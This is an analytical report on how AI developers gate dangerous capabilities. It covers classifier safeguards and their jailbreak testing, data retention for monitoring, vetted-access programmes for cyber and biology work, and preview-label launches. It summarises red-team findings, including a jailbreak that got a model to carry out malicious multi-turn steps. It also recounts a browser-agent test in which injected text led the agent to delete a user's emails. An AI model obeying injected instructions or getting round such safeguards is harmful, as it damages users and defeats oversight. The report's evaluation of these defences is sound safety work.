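Someone can spread an attack over many requests, each of which looks harmless to a classifier. To find such attacks, and new ways of bypassing the safeguards, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, a rule that also applies to future models of similar or greater ability. It covers business customers, including when they reach the models through another company's service. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records also help the company find harmless requests that its classifiers have caught.

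This was a problem for businesses that had previously bought Claude on terms under which Anthropic kept none of their data. A hospital or law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider would store their information. Anthropic soon made exceptions. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it offered eligible customers Fable 5.1 with no retention until a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready. The new system stores the records in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls and runs automated safety monitoring on them there.

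In November 2026, the default retention period was still 30 days and the replacement hadn't arrived. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extended the exception to some vetted security teams, which could keep their no-retention terms while using the restricted model. This is an odd result for a rule meant to support monitoring, because some of the users with the fewest blocks may also leave the fewest records. Anthropic has vetted these teams, but that doesn't help much if an intruder takes over one of their accounts.

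### How well the cyber block holds

In Anthropic's simplest test of the cyber block, Fable 5 ran in a mode that stops forbidden requests without diverting them to another model. It made no progress on the hacking tasks. Anthropic notes that the test involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. The result shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised hacking, which is necessary, but it is little evidence of how well they would stop an attacker who disguises it. App users could also get a different result, because Opus 4.8 would have taken over and perhaps completed some of the work.

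An outside test matched Anthropic's result. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told the Australian Computer Society's magazine, for its article *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, that he had given Fable 5 authorised, multi-step exploitation work and found that every turn went to Opus 4.8. This was an early test by one person, but it covered sustained work, which is harder to police than single questions.

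Attackers need to find a jailbreak, meaning a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. One of Anthropic's partners tried single harmful requests about hacking, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. This suggests the safeguards work well against people who copy techniques from the internet, but it shows much less about how they handle new ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a new jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

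In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks most or all forbidden tasks at once. This is the biggest testing figure, but it comes from a public contest on Opus 4.8, which drew roughly 100,000 attempts. The contest used the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, because Anthropic has to train a separate probe for each model.

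The number of hours is also an estimate. If it is right, attempts averaged 36 seconds, so most must have been quick. Participants couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, and they had no API. A private contest did use Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded, but it was brief and Anthropic's identity checks limited the number of participants. The bounty is decent evidence that a crowd making mostly short attempts will fail, but not that a well-funded team would fail if it had a month.

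AISI's testers resemble such a team more closely, although they had little time. After their early success with single questions, they needed about two more days to extend the jailbreak to tasks in which the model takes actions over several turns. The jailbreak sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps, but the testers couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long attack. They were still working on this when Anthropic released it. In the findings that Anthropic published, AISI warned against treating the time it took as a measure of how strong the safeguards were, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. A team with its tools ready might have been faster, but the remaining work needed for a universal jailbreak might also have been the hardest part.

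Other professional testers had mixed results. They mostly tested Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an approach it had developed against earlier safeguards, and then got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It also succeeded on some simpler tasks, but found no approach that worked generally. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get a model to produce ransomware and failed.

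Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, told ACS that such safeguards don't survive "even the laziest adversary". The evidence from Fable 5 contradicts him about lazy adversaries, but it doesn't show that the safeguards stop determined ones, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. It aimed to make a bypass slow and expensive enough that it could detect the attacker before the damage spread. The block depends on this monitoring, so the exceptions to the retention rule matter more than they would if the classifiers were unbreakable.

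### The price of a coarse gate

Fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback, so the gates were a minor nuisance for most customers. That figure is an average across all users, and some ask about restricted subjects more often than others. An accountant might never see a fallback, while a biologist might see one in almost every session. The figure also counts sessions rather than requests, so one diverted question in a session counts the same as fifty.

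Even when the fallback rate is low, most of the sessions that trigger a classifier can be harmless. Suppose that 5 per cent of a million sessions, or 50,000, trigger a classifier, and that one session in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the classifiers catch all 100 malicious sessions, the other 49,900 affected sessions, or 99.8 per cent, are harmless. The proportion of malicious sessions here is invented, but any broad gate on a rare danger will have this problem. A developer can accept it when the harm would be catastrophic and the fallback is good, but shouldn't describe the diverted users as suspects.

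Anthropic also tests how often its models refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent of them over the API. It ran that test with the classifiers and the switching between models turned on. A question that Opus 4.8 answers presumably doesn't count as a refusal, so the classifiers could divert many harmless questions to Opus 4.8 and the refusal rate would still be very low.

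The safeguards caused the most disruption in biology and chemistry. People who asked Fable 5 to interpret a laboratory result, explain a symptom or help them study biology could get an answer from the older model instead. Anthropic knew this would happen. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), building a more precise classifier first would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

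A precise classifier is difficult to build because the same work can be medical or malicious. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with similar work might come from a drug company or a poisoner, and a competent poisoner would write it to look like the drug company's. The classifier has only the user's text to go on, so it can't verify who the user is or what they will do with the answer. Anthropic therefore blocks dual-use work (work with both good and harmful applications) as well as plainly harmful work. As a safety margin, it also blocks some requests that are very probably innocent.

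A developer can narrow that margin immediately by making the classifier less sensitive, at the risk of missing more dangerous requests. Alternatively, it can train the classifier to distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones more accurately, but this takes longer because the developer has to rewrite the rules, prepare new training examples and test the result against attacks. Anthropic chose the slower method, and its August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing. This suggests that the company was willing to allow the great majority of the requests the original gate diverted, once it could identify them.

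The update came 59 days after the launch, although a suspension in June took both models off sale for part of that time. If Anthropic had waited for the better classifier, programmers and accountants would have gone without Fable 5 in the meantime, and biologists would have gained nothing. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, defends the broad gate on similar grounds. It argues that "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos" but Opus for every request. The review calls Fable 5's refusal to discuss its own system card annoying, but says Opus 4.8 did that job well enough.

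This is a good defence of diversion in the apps, where a customer whose question goes to Opus 4.8 is about as well off as before the launch. It is weaker for the API, where software without fallback set up gets no answer. It also doesn't justify leaving the gate as it was. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, told his followers that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", and the company's product head, Dianne Penn, told Goldman that it was working on the problem. When a gate catches so much harmless work, every affected customer gives the developer a reason to loosen it. That pressure is healthy if it leads to a better classifier, but it also creates a commercial motive to cut into the part of the safety margin that was protecting people.

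The number of false positives can also fall without any improvement in the classifier. A false positive is a blocked request that the developer didn't intend to block, so the count depends on the developer's policy. Anthropic reported 60 per cent fewer cyber false positives for Fable 5.1, and attributed part of the drop to its decision to let people use the model to find vulnerabilities. That decision may be sensible, but it means the 60 per cent figure doesn't measure only improvement in the classifier.

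### The same science test with and without the safeguards

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only Fable has the safeguards for general use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of autonomous scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The loss of 0.7 percentage points is small compared with the gain of 22 points over Fable 5.1, which scored 52.6 per cent.

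A rough calculation suggests that the safeguards rarely intervened. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7 per cent on the same test, 16.6 points below Mythos 5.2. If Fable 5.2 had diverted about 4 per cent of the test's tasks to a model about as good as Opus 5.5, and those tasks were typical, it would have lost 0.7 points. The models that actually receive diverted requests are older and probably weaker, which would make the share even smaller. Ordinary variation between runs could also account for some of the 0.7-point gap.

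So a scientist whose work looks like the average task in this test loses almost nothing by using the public model, but scientists in some fields lose more. Even after the August update, Anthropic diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and regarded Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The same table has a score for Mythos 5.2 on designing proteins that bind to a target, but none for Fable 5.2. A protein designer deciding which model to apply for would need that missing score, or the score of Opus 5, which would answer many of the questions.

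## Choosing who gets the withheld capability

A developer that withholds a capability from the public still has good reasons to give it to some people, because the skills that help an attacker also help a defender. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems before criminals do, needs most of the same capabilities as a criminal. Even a programmer who only wants to check that a patch works may have to write an exploit and confirm that it fails.

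Withholding the capability from everyone wouldn't stop attackers either, because they could still steal a model or download a rival's weights. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

### The case for differential access

Differential access means arranging access to a dangerous capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Blocking a skill can prevent misuse, but differential access also requires the developer to find the defenders who would benefit most and help them use the model. If a capability is only mildly risky, the developer can release it to everyone and encourage security teams to adopt it. If it is more dangerous, the developer can sort users into access tiers. For the most dangerous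 capabilities, it can limit access to a handful of organisations, or run the model on their behalf and give them only the results.

A developer choosing which defenders get access has to consider how much damage an attack on each would do and how well each could use and protect the model. A company that makes an operating system ranks high on both. A small water company may be vital to a town but have no staff who could run the model or notice an intruder in its accounts, so giving it access might mainly help an intruder. The developer could probably protect the town better by giving access to the security contractor that looks after several such companies.

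The argument also depends on defenders using their head start to fix flaws. By June, according to Anthropic, models like Mythos Preview were finding so many flaws that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. A partner that finds a thousand flaws and patches fifty is a little safer, but it now holds a list of unpatched flaws that would be valuable to a thief. Early access is therefore most useful to organisations that can repair code and get the repair to its users.

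To run such a scheme, a developer needs identity checks, capability controls and monitoring. Identity checks help it decide whom to approve and confirm at each sign-in that the same person has come back. Capability controls set what each approved user can do. A classifier that detects only hacking does less damage to legitimate work than a tight limit on requests or document length, which would weaken the model for every purpose. Monitoring helps the developer catch stolen accounts and approved users who stray from approved work. Defenders have good reason to dislike being monitored, since the records may describe weaknesses they haven't fixed yet.

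### What Daybreak permits

OpenAI uses all three in Daybreak, its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. The company started the programme in February 2026 under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). By November, the programme had three levels of access, although the models at each level have changed.

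| Level | Who can have it | What the user gets | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone who can use the models | General models with ordinary safeguards | Threat modelling, code review, patching |
| Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6 Astra | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that patches work |
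| Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more general models, including Astra, and access to specialised cyber models | Penetration testing, exploit development |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three earlier access levels that roughly match these. Asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards refused and offered safer help, such as a script to detect vulnerable versions. With the safeguards for trusted users, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. OpenAI then asked for the exploit to run against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined even with the trusted-user safeguards, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, built the attack and took over a local test server. The request contained no evidence that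 the user had permission to attack the live address, so OpenAI has to check this before it approves the user, or find out afterwards.

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18 and have a paid plan. They must also pass an identity check. In April, Willison's blog post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described the check as a photo of a government-issued ID, processed by a company called Persona. Applicants also need a hardware security key, a small physical device used for signing in. The stricter account settings disable passwords and codes sent by text or email, and someone who loses every way of signing in may lose the account. OpenAI gave its existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements.

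Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor has little to do with trustworthiness. An honest person who handles security for one small firm could fail on it, while an equally honest maintainer of a popular program would do well.

Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals may have it as an exception. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, one of the specialised models, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. OpenAI then verifies the organisation's security setup, and requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the API must come from a network address on an agreed list. Some safeguards still apply at this level.

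Once an organisation has approval, its administrators must still switch Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, each user must also turn on a toggle, which is off by default. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, because a programmer doing ordinary work keeps the ordinary safeguards. It is a weaker defence against an intruder who has taken over an approved account, because the intruder can turn on the toggle too.

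An approved company can't resell Daybreak or build it into a product for its customers. OpenAI has vetted the company but not those customers, so one careless reseller could defeat the purpose of the vetting. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for customer-facing work. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access.

### What vetting establishes

Vetting can establish who applicants are, where they work and what they say they want. For its biology programme, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on behalf of the organisation, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. These checks should stop an advertising agency that applies to do virology, but they would not stop a virologist who lies about the purpose, because the stated purpose would still fit the institution's mission.

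A hardware key establishes even less about the user, only that the person signing in has the device. It protects against stolen passwords, a common problem worth solving, but not against an employee who turns dishonest, because that employee already has the key.

No check made when someone applies can establish what they will intend six months later, or whether each future target has agreed to be attacked. A penetration tester with a genuine contract to attack one bank could use the model to attack another. OpenAI forbids work that goes beyond a user's permission, but this relies on users obeying the rule and on OpenAI noticing when they don't. If it does notice, knowing the user's real name allows it to ban them and identify them to the police. That is a serious threat to someone with a career to lose, but presumably worries an intelligence officer with a cover job much less.

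Vetting therefore needs to be combined with monitoring. For the same reason, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its equivalent of Daybreak, is mostly closed to customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default, and Bedrock does not yet support it. It is frustrating that an honest security team can lose access because of its cloud provider, but without monitoring, the program would have to rely entirely on applications to prevent abuse.

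### Anthropic's route from invitation to application

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 invited partners in early April through Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among them. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Jacobs's figure of about 150 for the preview seems to count only this June group. The new partners included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, and many maintained code that other organisations relied on.

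Anthropic chose its partners by how much harm an attack on their code could do. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic did not publish a scoring system or any other way for outsiders to compare candidates.

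In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, which is too many for any company to choose by invitation. Anthropic already had the Cyber Verification Program, which took applications and offered a single level of relaxed safeguards on some of its weaker models. In October, it divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. It later added Mythos 5.2.

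| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

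Anthropic's evidence requirements are unusually specific. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in its own name in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with neither must have been a registered business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and provide recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference. These requirements provide some evidence of competence as well as identity. But Anthropic accepts an organisation's own assurance that it carries out background checks and meets the other security conditions.

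Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, and applicants must explain what they can't do in the tier below. The tier is for people who attack systems such as power grids with permission, so running a grid isn't enough to qualify. The operators who hire these people can usually do their own defensive work with Defense Access.

Anthropic includes Mythos models in every tier of its scheme and varies the safeguards by tier, while OpenAI reserves its specialised cyber models for Red organisations. A lone bug hunter on a paid Anthropic plan can therefore apply to use a stronger successor to the model that about 50 organisations had in April. Anthropic's approach gives individuals more access, but it depends more heavily on classifiers, because a Defense Access user is working with a model that can do much more than the tier allows. On a Team plan,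 a Defense Access approval intended for security staff also applies to every other user in the organisation.

Anthropic is also more flexible about customers. A security firm can apply separately to use Claude on a client's behalf if its own staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose customers never direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

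Biology followed the same route a little later. According to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), the Life Sciences Verification Program was still invitation-only on 5 September. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had opened 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026), so a researcher could get Claude for free but have no way to apply for relaxed biology safeguards. By late November, Anthropic was inviting applications from life scientists. The biology and cybersecurity programmes are separate, so approval for cybersecurity leaves the biology safeguards in place. This is a good rule, because skill at finding software flaws doesn't show that someone should design proteins.

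### Who should choose?

OpenAI said in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible, using objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. Anthropic had begun Glasswing with invited partners earlier that month, and Willison took the new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos.

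But in the same announcement, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. About three weeks later, it released GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI can reply that the restriction made very little difference to most defenders. Any defender who passed the checks could have GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, which the company considered enough for the vast majority of defensive work. It intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive with security tasks, but not much more capable. The reply holds for someone who reviews code or analyses malware, but not for a penetration tester at a chain of shops who kept running into refusals. The tester could prove their identity and still not qualify, because the shops weren't critical infrastructure. OpenAI had decided centrally whose defence came first. That was probably reasonable for a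 model that would attack a live server on request, but the April principle was too broad to describe the decision.

The best argument for inviting only a small group is that one bad admission can do serious harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one approved user in a thousand is malicious or has lost control of their account. A programme with 1,000 users would contain one such person, and one with 100,000 would contain 100. Open application might well raise the rate, since attackers can apply too. A small group is also easier to watch and to help, and a developer that starts with the makers of widely used software can protect millions of people through a few dozen partners. These advantages are considerable when the developer doesn't yet know how well its safeguards work.

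One argument for open application is that a developer knows little about who the defenders are, and those it leaves out face the same attackers as everyone else. A volunteer may maintain a small piece of code that thousands of products depend on without anyone at an AI company having heard of her. An application form lets her put herself forward. Published criteria also make favouritism harder, because a rejected firm can compare its evidence with them.

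How quickly a developer should admit people depends largely on how soon attackers will have comparable tools. If that is years away, the developer can admit people slowly, but if it is months away, defenders still waiting for access will soon be at a disadvantage. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months therefore supports a short period of invitations followed by open application. The company roughly followed this course, opening applications for a Mythos-class model about six months after Glasswing began. For the most dangerous work, where a single misuse could do great damage, a small and closely supervised group remains easier to justify.

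### Large firms, small countries and refused defenders

One complaint about selective access is that it favors firms that are already large. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google got Mythos Preview months before a small competitor could apply for anything like it. Defenders reply that these firms' code runs nearly everywhere, so a flaw that Microsoft fixes in Windows is fixed for its customers too. Customers do benefit from the patches, but the early partners also gained experience with the model, which they don't have to share.

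Selection also has commercial value for smaller firms. Reclaim Security, a vendor, announced that its acceptance into Anthropic's programme "moves that advantage closer for the teams we serve". This kind of marketing puts rejected competitors at a disadvantage. Published criteria reduce the problem, but the developer still applies them, sometimes to its own customers or rivals. An independent body that accredited security professionals would have less of a conflict of interest, but it would have to work quickly so that defenders got access while it was still useful.

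Smaller countries have a different complaint, that they are being left out. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from just over 15 countries, so most countries had none in that group. Anthropic answers that many of the partners maintain code used around the world, including by governments, and that it intends to expand much further. SiliconANGLE relayed a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

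This answers the complaint for software that countries share, but less so for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or hospital records. An attack on the tax system of a country of five million people could be a disaster there with far fewer than 100 million victims, so a developer that ranks partners by the number of people affected will tend to reach such countries last. Applications help, because a national security team no longer has to wait for an invitation. But a foreign team that wants Specialized Access must accept a review involving the US government, and when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 after a US export order, it restored access for a set of US organisations. A government might reasonably hesitate to rely on a tool for its defences if another government can help restrict access to it.

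The third group is honest defenders whom the developer turns away. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers exploit development, even though some of the best vulnerability research comes from people working alone. Other defenders are still waiting for review. Anthropic warns that reviews for Red Team Access are taking more than two weeks because of high demand.

People refused access by either company can still use its ordinary models to review code and suggest patches. At Anthropic, applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. This is reasonable for a company that wants to fix its own software, but much less satisfactory for an independent penetration tester, whose job consists of the tasks that the lower tiers exclude. The best remedy would be to let such testers prove their individual competence,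 perhaps with the certificates and published findings that Anthropic already accepts from firms, and to monitor them more closely in exchange.

### A proposal with a ceiling

These programmes all assume that some vetted group can safely have any capability the developer has built. Toh and Jain (2026) reject that assumption in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which proposes three tiers and a capability limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however carefully its users are vetted.

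Their tiers sort AI systems as well as people. Tier 1 is for learning, with deliberately limited models that anyone can use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with stricter identification as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations can use and only with full records. A regulator would give each system a tier on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest result counts:

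T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A moderately capable model that can act for long periods without supervision could belong in Tier 3 because of its autonomy alone. Calling it an educational tool wouldn't lower its tier.

Toh and Jain then treat the breadth of access as a number, X, from 0 for no access to 1 for unrestricted anonymous downloads. They set two limits:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S) and C ≤ C_max

The permitted breadth (B) stays the same or shrinks as capability (C), autonomy (A) or the stakes (D) increase, and stays the same or grows as demonstrated safety (S) improves. It reaches zero when capability hits its ceiling, C_max.

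Daybreak has no equivalent of C_max. For its newest specialised model, OpenAI added another approval within Red. Anthropic forbids some acts in every tier, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, but those rules limit how people may use a capability that the model still has. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards is closer to C_max, but it allows work to resume once the safeguards exist, whereas Toh and Jain's ceiling has no such exception.

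The ceiling, C_max, is hard to locate. Toh and Jain take the idea from a companion proposal, which sets it at the point beyond which people could no longer keep effective control, but they give no measured value for it. Their conditions on B specify only the direction in which access should change, so a very permissive regulator and a very strict one could both satisfy them. The ceiling is still a useful addition, because a developer that only adds tiers never has to consider whether a capability is too dangerous for even its most trusted users.

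Toh and Jain also want national AI safety institutes or an international standards body to run the system, instead of developers. That would remove some of the conflict of interest in letting an AI company choose among its own customers and rivals. It wouldn't stop capability from being concentrated in fewer hands, which they admit is an effect of restricting frontier systems. In one respect, their proposal would exclude far more people than the 2026 schemes do, because Tier 3 covers a whole system rather than certain subjects. An accountant who now uses Fable 5 for spreadsheets would have to work for a vetted organisation or use a weaker model.

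## Launching under a preview label

Developers use the preview label for products with a few users and for products with millions. It can mean that only a few people have access, as with Claude Mythos Preview. It can also warn users to expect faults in a product that is open to anyone, or to anyone who pays. Developers sometimes use the label as an excuse for releasing a product without its safety report.

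Only a small number of users limits exposure by itself. A warning may make cautious people more cautious, but it doesn't take away any user-days. A missing report doesn't either, and it leaves users with less to be cautious about, since they don't know what the developer's tests found. A reader can usually work out what a particular label means with four checks:

1. Count the users. Look for a fixed number, a waitlist or a list of approved organisations. If every subscriber can switch the product on, the label is only a warning, whatever the law counts as deployment.
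2. Look for an end date. Without one, the preview can last as long as the developer likes.
3. Look for a condition of exit, and ask whether an outsider could tell when the developer has met it. A score on a named test would qualify, but "when we are confident" would not.
4. Look for the safety report, and compare its date with the date on which people got access.

The first check is worth repeating each time the developer gives more people access, because the preview label often stays the same as the number of users grows.

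### A browser agent with 1,000 users

In August 2025, Anthropic launched Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's own browser. Like ChatGPT agent, it is vulnerable to prompt injection. In one of Anthropic's tests, a fake message about "mailbox hygiene" contained an instruction to delete emails, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

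Anthropic published the results of its attack tests at launch, in *Piloting Claude in Chrome*. It had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude in an autonomous mode that asks the user for fewer approvals. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that people can't see, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero.

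Willison called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining that releasing such agents without complete protection could be a good idea. He also pointed out that the figure was for the autonomous mode, which Anthropic didn't recommend, so a user who kept the default settings had more chances to stop an attack. His objection to a general release was still sound, and Anthropic more or less agreed. The company wanted the percentages "much closer to zero" before it made the extension more widely available. Until then it admitted 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan for individuals, and asked for testers who had nothing safety-critical or sensitive on their machines.

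The pilot had a cap, published results and an exit condition, but it had no end date and the exit condition had no numerical threshold. The dates when access widened come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), except the last, which comes from Anthropic's blog.

| Date | Who could use it | What it could newly do | Attack results published with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release | 11.2 per cent with safeguards |
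| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Keep working on long tasks in the background | None |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs | None |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Run on a schedule, and carry out an approved plan without asking again | 1.4 per cent for the best model, on a new test |
| 18 December 2025 | All paying subscribers | Learn a task from a recording | None |
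| 26 August 2026 | All paying subscribers, with the beta label gone | Approve its own actions when a classifier finds them safe | 0 to 0.3 per cent for the newest models, on a harder test |

The September expansions are hard to reconcile with the condition for ending the preview. Anthropic had also promised to expand gradually as its safeguards improved, and they may have improved by then, but when it announced the new users it listed features and gave no new attack rate. The first 1,000 users could have accumulated at most 21,000 user-days in three weeks. The 10,000 users could have accumulated 130,000 in the next 13 days, about six times as many.

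The evidence was much better in November. Anthropic tested the old and new safeguards in the same way, using an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Sonnet 4, the new safeguards cut the attacker's success rate from 10.7 per cent to 2.0 per cent. Under the new safeguards, the rate ranged from 1.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.4 per cent for Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had made the extension's default model in October. Anthropic warned that even 1 per cent was a "meaningful risk". On the same day, it let Claude carry out a whole approved plan without further permission, although in August it had called permissions the first line of defence. The expansion therefore gave Claude more autonomy as well as more users, and the attack rate measures only part of that change.

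Nine months later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported results that showed how much the November figures had depended on the test. The company had retired its original test because none of the attacks in it succeeded against the newest models, and it now used stronger attacks supplied by professional testers. Of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5, 17.6 per cent succeeded with no additional safeguards and 16.7 per cent succeeded with the best safeguards of November 2025. Those safeguards stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about four in five on the earlier test. No attacks succeeded against newer models with newer safeguards, except on Fable 5, where 0.3 per cent did.

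The success rate against real users that winter was probably lower than one in six, since few criminals write attacks as good as a professional tester's. But when Anthropic opened the extension to every paying subscriber in December, it relied on defences that a skilled attacker could mostly have ignored, though it presumably didn't know this at the time. It deserves credit for running the new test on the old safeguards and publishing an unflattering result. From December 2025 to August 2026, the extension kept its "beta" label, but the label no longer restricted access for anyone who paid for Claude.

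### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. Critics objected that Google had promised to publish this kind of information and hadn't. They didn't claim to have found a particular danger in the model. According to Fortune (2025), Google had made safety promises to the US government, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to being open about its risk assessments. The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke the commitments Google had signed in Seoul.

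A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a model card. Critics were complaining about the lack of disclosure, not accusing Google of skipping safety tests, and the spokesperson conceded that the report was not yet out. If Google had finished testing before the release, it already had the results that people wanted to read.

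People need the information in a report while they are deciding whether to use the model and for what. A late report doesn't meet that need, even if Google could argue that it still keeps a promise to report. Google could also argue that a card for an experimental model goes out of date quickly, but it could have published a short, dated card in March and revised it later. By 9 May it had published a card for what it now called the "preview" version, and that card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), said that Google might update such cards from time to time.

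In the same card, Google put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available. A developer with that rule can delay its fullest report by keeping the preview label on, and may never have to write one if the model never leaves preview. Something like this had already happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's cards, has no entry for that model, and Google explains in a footnote that it was released "as an experimental model only".

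### Thirteen days with Gemini 4 Argon

Google's record on model cards has since improved. The index gives the date of each card's latest version, so a card dated on launch day can't have been late. The card for Gemini 3.6 Flash is dated 21 July 2026, the launch date given in *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here* (Sankrityayan, 2026). For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google also published a separate assessment of severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google, 2025).

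Google also limited who could use Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 but did not release it to the public. Its chief AI architect explained that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that a vetted group of cybersecurity experts would get the model first, that the US government would get early access, and that Google would collect testers' feedback before a wider release. The experts got access through Google's Fairwind Program. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets the organisations in the program, restricts use to approved teams, and forbids sharing or reselling access.

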